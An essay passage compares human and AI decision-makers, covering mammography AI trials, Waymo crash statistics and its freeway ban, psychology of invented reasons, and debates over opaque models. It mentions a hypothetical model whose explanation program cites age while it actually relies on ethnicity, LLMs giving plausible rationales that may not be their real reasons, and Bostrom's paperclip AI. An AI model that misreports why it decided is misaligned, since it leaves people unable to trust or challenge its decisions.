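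*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the trial's interim analysis, which covered 80,033 women. With the software, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the researchers reported only that detection had not fallen. Radiologists using the software called back 2.2% of women for more tests, compared with 2.0% under double reading, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

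Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0, with 44% less reading for radiologists and no significant rise in false positives. Double reading of 1,000 exams takes about 2,000 readings, so a 44% reduction saves nearly 900.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some tumors grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next appointment. The position paper reports 12% fewer of them in the group with the software. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the comparison to show that the new routine was no worse, which would be an improvement because it requires so much less reading.

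Sensitivity was also 6.7 percentage points higher in the software group, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it can rise even if the number of interval cancers doesn't fall. If both groups had 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women, sensitivity would be 5.0/6.8, or 74%, under double reading and 6.4/8.2, or 78%, with the software. More than half of the reported gain could therefore come from extra detections alone. The panel considers finding most of these extra cancers a real benefit, because they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

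None of this evidence depends on anyone understanding the network. The trial supports the new routine but doesn't show that the routine needed an opaque network, because no group used an interpretable model or the software alone. The trial tested version 1.7 of the software. *Performance across different versions* examines Norwegian data in which version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Version 2.1 is probably an improvement, but a hospital that installs it is using software the trial didn't test.

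Transparency probably has little to do with why the software succeeded and the bail scores struggled. The software was built to find the same thing radiologists were looking for, while Virginia's judges cared about youth as well as risk. The software's score also determined how many radiologists would read an exam, so it had an effect even when a radiologist disagreed with it. Researchers can also count the cases that both the software and the radiologists missed, because women with a clear result stay under observation.

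### How Waymo built its human baseline

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the most detailed comparison of a machine with people. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

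Waymo's own researchers built the human baseline and published the method in peer-reviewed journals. It works as follows:

1. They take crashes from police records in the areas where Waymo operates, along with official estimates of the miles people drive there. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
2. They divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the number of miles.
3. They raise the injury figure, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police.
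4. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

The resulting rates are 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for people and 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction in the third step, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag goes off, and the reduction there is also 82%, so the correction doesn't explain the overall result. The fourth step matters because the human rate differs so much between places. It is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

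The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization, provides an outside check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer such crashes than people over about 50 million miles, and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, the rate was 4% higher than for people. The check isn't fully independent, since only Waymo knows how far its cars drive. It releases that figure voluntarily, and other companies don't release theirs.

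The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. In other work, Waymo has compared its cars with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment. Some drivers of recent models also drive drunk, so even this comparison is not with good drivers alone.

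### The freeway ban

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving or testing its driverless cars on freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame the week before. Another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

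Waymo told Paoletto (2026) that the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets as well. It still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Sataua (2026) (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Both sides can be right about the facts. The 82% figure leaves out freeways because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, and Auto Service World notes that the IIHS study excluded them too. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone also doesn't add to the crash rate, although the next one may hit a worker. The DMV was looking at a specific fault that had come back after an attempt to fix it. States suspend individual drivers for dangerous conduct without checking whether they crash more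 than average, so the ban doesn't necessarily mean that California holds machines to a higher standard. But the same software drives every Waymo car, so a single fault can get the whole fleet banned from freeways.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that many of the recorded miles were driven by older versions because the software and the cars keep changing. Waymo says on its website that it pools versions to have enough data, and that recent miles make up a growing share because the fleet has grown. Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but thinks robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" to expand.

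### Which human to compare with

Waymo's main figure compares a machine with the average human. Angelova and colleagues' results for the top 10% of judges suggest a comparison with the best humans. In MASAI and Dane County, the important comparison involves a human who has the machine's help. These baselines can lead to different decisions, as the example of an invented hospital shows. The hospital figures all assume the same rate of false alarms.

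| Who reads the scans | Cancers missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 26 |
| Software alone | 22 |
| Average radiologist with the software | 20 |
| Best radiologist | 18 |

If the only alternative were the average radiologist, the hospital should let the software read the scans alone, because it finds four more cancers in every hundred. The best radiologist finds four more than the software, so a patient who could choose would ask for her, but she can't read every scan. If she read a tenth of them and the software read the rest, the hospital would miss 21.6 cancers per hundred, which is still more than if every radiologist used the software. On these numbers, the hospital should keep its radiologists and buy the software for them.

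That conclusion depends on how well radiologists use the advice. If they often overruled the software when it was right, they might miss 24 with its help, and the software alone would be the better choice. The same was true of most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. A hospital has to run a trial to find out how many its radiologists would miss with the software's help, because it can't calculate this from the accuracy of the software and of its staff, and laboratory studies of reliance give only a rough idea.

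The same calculation can show how much accuracy a hospital gains by accepting opacity. The average radiologist misses 20 cancers with the opaque software and 26 without it. If the hospital could also buy an interpretable model, and radiologists using it missed 21, they would find five of the six extra cancers without the opaque software. The hospital would then be accepting opacity to find one more cancer.

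## How well people explain their decisions, and what the public asks of machines

A radiologist can usually give a reason for calling a patient back. This makes her decision more transparent than one from opaque software only if the reason she gives is what actually led to the decision. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people's explanations are accurate, mostly by changing something that affects people's choices and then asking them for their reasons.

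### Reasons that leave out the cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In one experiment, 52 passersby compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewer asked about it directly.

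In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did tasks such as naming a detergent. The researchers expected the pair "ocean" and "moon" to make students think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, the cue raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

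Some of those students probably gave the true reason for their answer. If 10% would have said "Tide" without the cue, about half of the 20% who said it after the cue would have said it anyway, perhaps because their mother used it. The students as a group overlooked the cue's effect, but we can't tell which of them gave a false reason. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right that another cause mattered more.

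They suggest that people explain a choice by asking themselves what would plausibly lead to it, as an outsider would, rather than by looking inward for its cause. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long file on a woman applying to work at a crisis center. They varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive, had a superb academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers made four judgments about her and then estimated how much each fact had influenced each judgment. Other people, who hadn't read the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments. The table gives correlations.

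| Judgment | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers knew what had affected their judgment of the woman's intelligence, but the outsiders guessed it just as well, since it is common knowledge that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports matched the outsiders' guesses but showed little correlation with the real effects. But each correlation is based on only five facts, so the low ones are very uncertain.

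If this account is right, professionals should explain their decisions best where their field agrees on which factors should count. A judge who applies a short list of legal factors is closer to the intelligence case than to the liking case, though she could still miss the influence of something not on the list.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't tell us how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people might do better if they paid attention to their thinking as it happened. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that their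 own data don't hold up after allowing for participants' responses to cues about what the experimenter expects.

### Choice blindness

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, pointed out that nobody had a research program continuing this work, although it was among the most cited in the study of consciousness. They had already devised a method that could catch individuals giving false reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times used a card trick to hand over the other one.

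People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported in an interview afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. People with unlimited time to choose did somewhat better than those who had two or five seconds.

Some of the reasons must have been invented. A person who had picked a blonde woman and then received a picture of a dark-haired one might say he had chosen her for her dark hair. Others clearly came from the original choice, as when somebody praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. Many were general enough to fit either face. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for swapped photographs and for their real choices.

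Johansson and colleagues note that, on a radical reading, this casts suspicion on people's explanations of their real choices too. But a true explanation can sound like a false one, so the similarity doesn't show how many of those explanations were false. It does suggest that a court can't judge whether an explanation is true by how confident and detailed it sounds.

Some participants might have noticed the swap and kept quiet, but Johansson told The Psychologist that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real. Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

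These choices were trivial, though, and people had little reason to remember why they preferred one face. A judge who had decided to jail a man would surely notice if the clerk recorded a release. The experiments show that people can easily and sincerely give false reasons, a failing they share with language models, but they don't show how often professionals do so at work.

### Parole rulings before and after a meal

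Most evidence about how well professionals explain their decisions comes from patterns in those decisions that their stated reasons leave out. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges who presided over parole boards. The judges averaged about 22 years of experience and spent about six minutes on each case. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor was about 65% at the start of a session, fell to nearly zero by the end, and returned to about 65% after the break. Prisoners heard early in a session still fared better when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, the time served and earlier imprisonment.

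The researchers suggest that as judges tire, they fall back on refusing parole, which is easier because it leaves the prisoner where he is. When the researchers later surveyed parole board members, including judges, the members were unaware that the order of cases made any difference. If the effect is real, this is better evidence about professionals' self-knowledge than a study of people choosing between stockings.

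That depends on whether the order of cases was unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues say that the order depended almost entirely on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges decided when to take a break without knowing the next case. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) describes two objections. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard argued that prisoners who appear soon after a break are more likely to have a lawyer with them. Glöckner (2023) used a simulation to argue that judges who aim for a certain session length could produce a similar pattern without getting tired.

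Glöckner's objection works because favorable rulings took longer, 7.4 minutes on average versus 5.2 for refusals. A judge who always stops after an hour has time for eight favorable rulings or eleven refusals. She can fit in an eleventh case only if she grants at most one of the eleven requests, so any session that includes an eleventh case consists almost entirely of refusals. On a graph that combines many sessions, she would seem to grow harsher toward the end, even if fatigue never affected her.

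Meier and colleagues tested both objections on new data from the same setting, covering 2005 to 2008. They found a "similar, though weaker" pattern. Neither the presence of a lawyer nor the lawyer's experience explained it, and they saw little sign that a target session length did. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this isn't independent confirmation. The order of cases probably affects the rulings, but by less than a fall from 65% to zero.

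They also estimated that for each percentage point a prisoner's place in the order added to his chance of parole, his chance of returning to prison by 2013 fell by 0.6 points. If that estimate is right, the extra refusals late in a session didn't protect the public.

### Inconsistency and opacity

Judges may respond to other irrelevant factors. Meier and colleagues cite studies in which judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost or when the temperature was higher, and more leniently on a defendant's birthday. Researchers who test enough irrelevant factors will find some links by chance, so any single such result deserves caution.

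Differences between decision-makers are easier to establish, as with the strict and lenient judges in Jung and colleagues' bail study. The Prison Policy Initiative, an advocacy group, reports in *Parole in Perspective* that American parole boards often refuse people for unclear reasons, and that the share of requests they grant differs widely between states. Some of that variation may come from differences in the law and in the prisoners who apply.

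A decision-maker can be inconsistent without being opaque. A public lottery would treat similar prisoners differently, and everyone could see why. Two judges may also disagree because one openly gives more weight to public safety, in which case their reasons explain the difference. A model made of 500 decision trees, by contrast, always gives the same answer to the same facts, but nobody can follow how it reaches that answer.

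The parole study provides some evidence that judges' decisions are opaque. Written refusals averaged 47 words and presumably did not mention when the judge had last eaten. A prisoner could not have discovered the effect of case order by reading his own ruling. The researchers found it by comparing hundreds of rulings, and they would look for a fault in an opaque model the same way. A parole board that wants to treat similar cases alike has a reason to use a fixed rule, but a published scorecard would be as consistent as an opaque model.

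### The feeling of understanding a human decision

People usually feel that they understand a judge better than an algorithm. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, argue that much of this feeling is an illusion. In each of their three experiments, about 400 online workers read about either a person or an algorithm that made a certain decision. Half rated how well they understood the process from 1 to 7 immediately, and the other half did so after trying to explain the process in detail.

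| Decision-maker | Rating before explaining | Rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who assesses the risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter who screens video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist who reads scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for the same task | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the process lowered every rating, but lowered the ratings for people more than those for algorithms. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19, and the radiologist's from 1.52 to 0.33. The recruiter still led the algorithm by 0.80.

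Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume another human does much the same. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge the risk of reoffending and told others that it is very difficult. Everyone then rated their understanding of the process before and after trying to explain it. For the judge, the rating fell by 1.38 points among people who had read that the task was easy and by 0.48 among those who had read that it was difficult, because the second group had claimed less understanding to begin with. The message made no significant difference for the algorithm. People who first described how they differed from a radiologist also claimed less understanding of how radiologists read scans.

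These experiments measure what onlookers know about judges, so they don't show that judges are black boxes. Even if a participant can't explain how a judge assesses risk, the judge may be able to, and a defendant's lawyer can ask her. Participants also had no information about how either decision-maker worked. If they had seen the four-line bail card, they might well have understood the algorithm better than they understood the judge.

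In three further experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, so the public does hold the double standard. An illusion of understanding may be only part of the reason. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, suggests that people trust a judge because she succeeded in a long and competitive career, and that a record of good decisions could lead them to trust an algorithm too.

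### When accuracy and explanation conflict

In surveys about explanations alone, people strongly support them. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. In representative samples from the United States and Britain, people rated the importance of being able to understand an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5, averaged over many uses. In an earlier American sample, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly by whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. People considered explanations more important when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce.

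People answered differently when they had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. In two of the studies, they moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the opposite. On average they preferred accuracy, and the preference was stronger with high stakes and scarce resources, the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important. These answers are compatible, because someone with a lot to lose has reason to care more about both accuracy and explanations.

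The preference for accuracy was also fairly weak. Judging by the reported statistics, the average answer in both studies was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions must have varied widely. In the larger study, each of the 1,344 participants saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and both factors had extremely small effects. In another version that didn't mention that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer significant.

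The slider also posed an odd choice, because an AI that is not at all accurate is useless even if anyone can explain it. The answers therefore don't measure whether people would give up one percentage point of accuracy for a model they could understand. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made accuracy more attractive by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries that faced more realistic options. In February 2019, 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, the jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than human experts but gave a full explanation. System B was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial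 explanation. System C was more accurate than the experts but gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Use | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

High stakes alone can't account for these votes, because the stakes were high in the criminal case too. The jurors' reasons suggest that they also considered how useful an explanation would be. A patient mainly needs the right diagnosis or a suitable kidney. One juror compared the kidney decision to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." A rejected job applicant or an offender could use an explanation to do better in future. Jurors also thought that the data behind hiring and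 criminal justice systems were more likely to be biased, and that people would need an explanation to find and challenge the bias. Some replied that human decisions in these fields are often biased too, and that AI might correct this.

In the criminal case, 15 jurors chose a system that was less accurate than human experts. They evidently did not think that beating the experts' accuracy was either necessary or sufficient. But they were told that they had to give up accuracy to get an explanation. That seems to be false for predicting reoffending, where rules that anyone can read have matched the accuracy of COMPAS.

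The choice of witnesses may also partly explain the difference between medicine and the other fields. Jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke support worker in the medical cases, but from people who would use the systems in the hiring and crime cases. The two juries also disagreed about which system to use for job applicants. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B.

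Doctors may want explanations more than patients do, because they have to answer for the decision. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but that survey didn't ask them to give up any accuracy for it.

### What people would do with an explanation

The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned BritainThinks to research how public bodies should tell people about their algorithms. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports on the 32 people who completed three rounds of online discussion about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. Hardly any of them had known that public bodies used algorithms. They came to think that all the information should be available somewhere, but expected to look at it only if something went wrong. They relied on journalists and researchers to examine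 it for them.

Participants most wanted to know what the algorithm did, why an organization was using it, and where they could ask a question or get more information. Technical details ranked last among ten categories. They wanted public bodies to tell people about an algorithm up front when it carried more risk or could affect them more seriously. These 32 people can't represent the country, but their answers suggest that most people would seldom read a model even if they could understand it. They would benefit mainly through the few who do read it, such as a reporter or a lawyer whose client has a grievance.

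An explanation can also make people accept a decision without helping them evaluate it. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 out of 7 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 with an explanation of the process and to 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to participants feeling that the court had shown them respect.

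Fewer appeals would be a benefit if the court's rulings were right, but the same explanations would also discourage people from appealing wrong ones. In addition, all three groups imagined a ruling that involved AI, so comparing them can't show whether people ask more of a machine than of a judge alone.

### What attitudes can establish

Public attitudes matter to any institution that depends on consent. People who regard a court's methods as illegitimate may appeal more often or stop cooperating, and a government should know this before it introduces a score. The surveys and juries provide some evidence about what people would accept, but most of it comes from people who were only imagining the decision.

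These results can't show which standard is right. Most respondents will never appear before a parole board, and a majority can be comfortable with a method whose mistakes harm other people. People also seem to trust human decisions more partly because they feel they understand them, a feeling that weakens once they try to explain how a judge decides. The jurors' reasons are more useful than their votes, because researchers can check whether offenders who receive an explanation do better afterwards and whether explanations help officials find bias.

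## The case for holding machines to the human standard

If judges often can't say why they ruled as they did, it may seem unfair to reject a machine because nobody can say how it reached its answer. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, which has drawn several replies. They think people should have a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its grounds, but they dispute how much the explanation has to contain.

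Zerilli and colleagues object to proposals that would let people inspect a system's internal workings, because nobody asks to inspect those of a judge. The engineers' association IEEE had drafted recommendations that overseers should have access to a system's logic and rules where possible. A House of Lords committee wanted regulators in law, medicine and finance to be able to require more transparent systems, even if they were less accurate.

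### Reasons and mechanisms

The argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing's behavior by its physical makeup, by how its parts work together, and by its beliefs and aims. Zerilli and colleagues imagine Mary, who stays home on a Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. That is all most people would want to know. A full record of her brain cells would be far longer and reveal less about her reasons. A judge explaining a sentence cites more beliefs, about the law and the facts, but gives the same kind of explanation, naming the few considerations that mattered most.

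We accept such explanations although they leave a lot out. A judge may say how much weight she gave each factor without being able to say how her mind arrived at those weights. In the common-law systems that Zerilli and colleagues discuss, appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, and a losing party often needs permission to appeal. The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs suggest that people are also often wrong about their own motives.

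For a machine, the equivalent would be an account of which facts counted and by how much. Zerilli and colleagues use the example of a driver who wants an insurer's cheapest rate. The insurer could list the facts that raised or lowered her estimated risk, describe a similar customer, report how many drivers of her age qualified, or tell her that she would have qualified if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. It can do all of this without examining the model's internal workings.

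Zerilli and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations of algorithmic decisions simplify, but so do the reasons people give for their own decisions. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli argued that an explanation is often good enough if it tracks the system's behavior. As a human benchmark, he proposed that the explanation should help people predict the system's outputs at least as well as a human decision-maker's reasons help them predict that person's decisions.

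A court could test this by showing lawyers some explained rulings by a judge and some explained outputs of a model, then asking them to predict the next hundred of each. If the judge's reasons raised the lawyers' success rate from 60% to 70%, the model's explanations would have to improve their predictions of its outputs by about as much.

Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. Parole decisions call for regular performance checks and published reasons, while a qualification or certificate may be enough for choosing which web page to show first. One objection is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, so we should hold both to a high standard. Another objection is that nobody can punish a machine, but they say punishment exists to counter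 bad motives, which machines don't have.

That second reply leaves out the organizations that choose the machine. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) points out that decision-makers control how opaque their algorithms are and may use opacity to avoid accountability. It advises against taking their claims that opacity is technically necessary at face value. A welfare office that buys an opaque model may have wanted fewer successful complaints as well as greater accuracy.

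Zerilli and colleagues also allow an exception that could cover many of the disputed cases. They say a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines could be far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They didn't extend this reasoning to transparency because, as far as they knew, nobody had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. But a published scorecard clearly is more transparent than a judge, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes this claim for risk scores that are simple, interpretable and public. If a court can use such a score without losing accuracy, the exception gives it a reason to demand more of the score than of its judges.

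### Hill's version of the argument

Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, reduces the argument to three steps:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So that worry is a mistake.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. But this version of the argument is stronger than the original. Zerilli and colleagues say that AI matches people "in some respects", and they agree with those who want more transparency but object to the demand to see a system's internals. Their abstract opens with general skepticism about concerns over opacity, which may be why Hill reads them as dismissing those concerns altogether.

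In a version closer to their text, people's stated reasons are enough for decisions at a given level of stakes, and opaque models can supply explanations of the same kind. Anyone who also wants to see inside the model then needs a reason that wouldn't apply equally to a judge. This version is easier to defend than Hill's, but the main objections still apply because it too relies on comparing human and machine explanations and on the claim that a similar level of transparency is good enough for both.

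### Whether people stick to the reasons they give

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts that people sometimes invent their reasons but argues that giving a reason also commits them to it. A recruiter might reject an applicant because she dislikes his photograph, but say that he lacks experience. If she then hires somebody equally inexperienced, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she starts rejecting inexperienced applicants, and the reason she made up becomes one she acts on.

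An opaque model with a separate explanation program has no such mechanism. Peters imagines a model that relies on ethnicity to predict reoffending, while the explanation program cites age because the two are correlated in the records. The program cannot influence the model, so its explanation will stay false for later defendants until a programmer corrects it. Peters adds that if the program could force the model to use only the factors it cites, the explanation could replace the model.

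Some of his evidence comes from later experiments on choice blindness. People who had given reasons for preferring a face they hadn't picked tended to pick that face when they chose again. Strandberg and others gave people false feedback about their own political opinions, and many who accepted it still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

Peters also argues that an expert's hunches may come from good reasons she has forgotten. A doctor who recognizes an illness at a glance may once have learned the signs one by one, from teachers who could explain why they were reliable. He concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way.

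The best reply is that a commitment affects only later decisions. The applicant whose photograph the recruiter disliked still got a false reason, and he is the one who has to decide whether to complain. Later applicants may get true reasons, but the recruiter adopted those reasons to cover up a dislike, and experience may not matter much for the job. The experiments have the same problem, since people stuck to a choice that the experimenter had made for them.

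Self-regulation also requires somebody to notice when a person is inconsistent. Accusations of inconsistency are rare, and Peters infers from this that people mostly do act on their stated reasons. But the accusations may instead be rare because hardly anyone compares one decision with the next. The Israeli parole board members who were surveyed had no idea that the order of cases might matter.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. He admits that people can fail to act on their stated reasons, and he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict decisions. His argument still refutes the claim that people are never more transparent than opaque AI. In practice, it supports preferring people mainly where colleagues, lawyers or higher courts check their reasons against what they do next.

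Peters's argument also raises a problem for the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. People who receive reasons in a familiar human style may assume that the machine's later decisions will be consistent with those reasons, as a doctor's probably would be. Telling people otherwise would correct this assumption, but Peters worries it could also make them distrust a very accurate system.

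The comparison with people has since spread to language models, which give fluent reasons when asked. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) describes a "parity-with-humans" view that invented reasons don't count especially against these models, because people also report their reasons imperfectly. The paper accepts that such reasons can be useful to readers, but argues that current evidence more often shows that a model can predict a decision or write a plausible rationale than that it can explain the decision.

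### Whether equal transparency is enough

Hill disputes only the second premise. He argues that the hidden part of human thinking evolved slowly and is much the same in everyone, so we know roughly what it can lead to. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals. The same opacity can therefore hide greater dangers in a machine than in a person.

His extreme example is an AI that finds a strange way to carry out its instructions and turns the universe into paper clips, a danger he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Nobody can fully explain a human decision either, but no human would make that one. Hill also has the more ordinary worry that opaque systems will discriminate in new ways that nobody is looking for. He adds that if there were new kinds of people who varied as much as AI systems do and might care as little about us, we shouldn't entrust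 decisions to people either. He therefore doesn't consider a stricter standard for AI a double standard. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) do defend a double standard for some uses.

Zerilli and colleagues could answer that Hill's description doesn't fit every machine. A bail model that nobody retrains gives the same answer to the same facts every time and can only produce a risk estimate. Human decision-makers also vary more than he suggests, as the gap between strict and lenient bail judges shows. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satire that treats people as a risky new technology, reports that when pathologists rated the same biopsy twice, their two ratings correlated at only 0.63. Hill's objection is more convincing for AI agents that can take many kinds of action in unfamiliar settings than for a fixed scoring model.

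Transparency may also not be the best protection against the dangers Hill describes. Researchers found the racial bias in the hospital cost score by testing it. If testing finds new kinds of discrimination more reliably than reading a model does, Hill's argument supports more testing. But people can test only for problems they have thought of, and somebody found the asthma rule by reading a model, so an unfamiliar system probably needs both testing and transparency.

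A simpler objection to the second premise is that a fault remains a fault when others share it. If parole judges can't tell prisoners that the time since lunch affected their cases, we should worry about parole hearings. Their failure is little reason to use a machine that can't give its real reasons either. The satire applies the same reasoning to people, suggesting that they shouldn't make important decisions until they meet basic standards of fairness, transparency and consistency.

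Zerilli and colleagues could agree, since they ask for the same standard for humans and machines and don't insist that it be low. Their best reply is that somebody has to decide these cases in the meantime. If a parole board rejects a more accurate machine for a fault its own members share, prisoners are still subject to that fault and get less accurate decisions. This reply is good when the only options are the opaque machine and the unaided board, but it doesn't justify choosing the opaque machine over a readable score that is just as accurate.

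### Treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London made a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors use both drugs because studies show that the drugs help. London adds that medical theories have often been plausible but wrong, so a convincing explanation can mislead. He concludes that hospitals should care more about whether a system's accuracy has been carefully tested for a particular use than about whether anyone can explain the system.

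The comparison with drugs would set a demanding standard if hospitals took it seriously. Regulators usually expect trials in patients before they approve a new drug, whereas many models have been tested only on how well they predict outcomes in old records. The pneumonia networks passed that kind of test even though they apparently treated asthma as protective. A trial that sent patients home on the network's advice might have exposed the mistake, but it would have put them at risk. The mammography software in the Swedish trial comes much closer to meeting London's standard.

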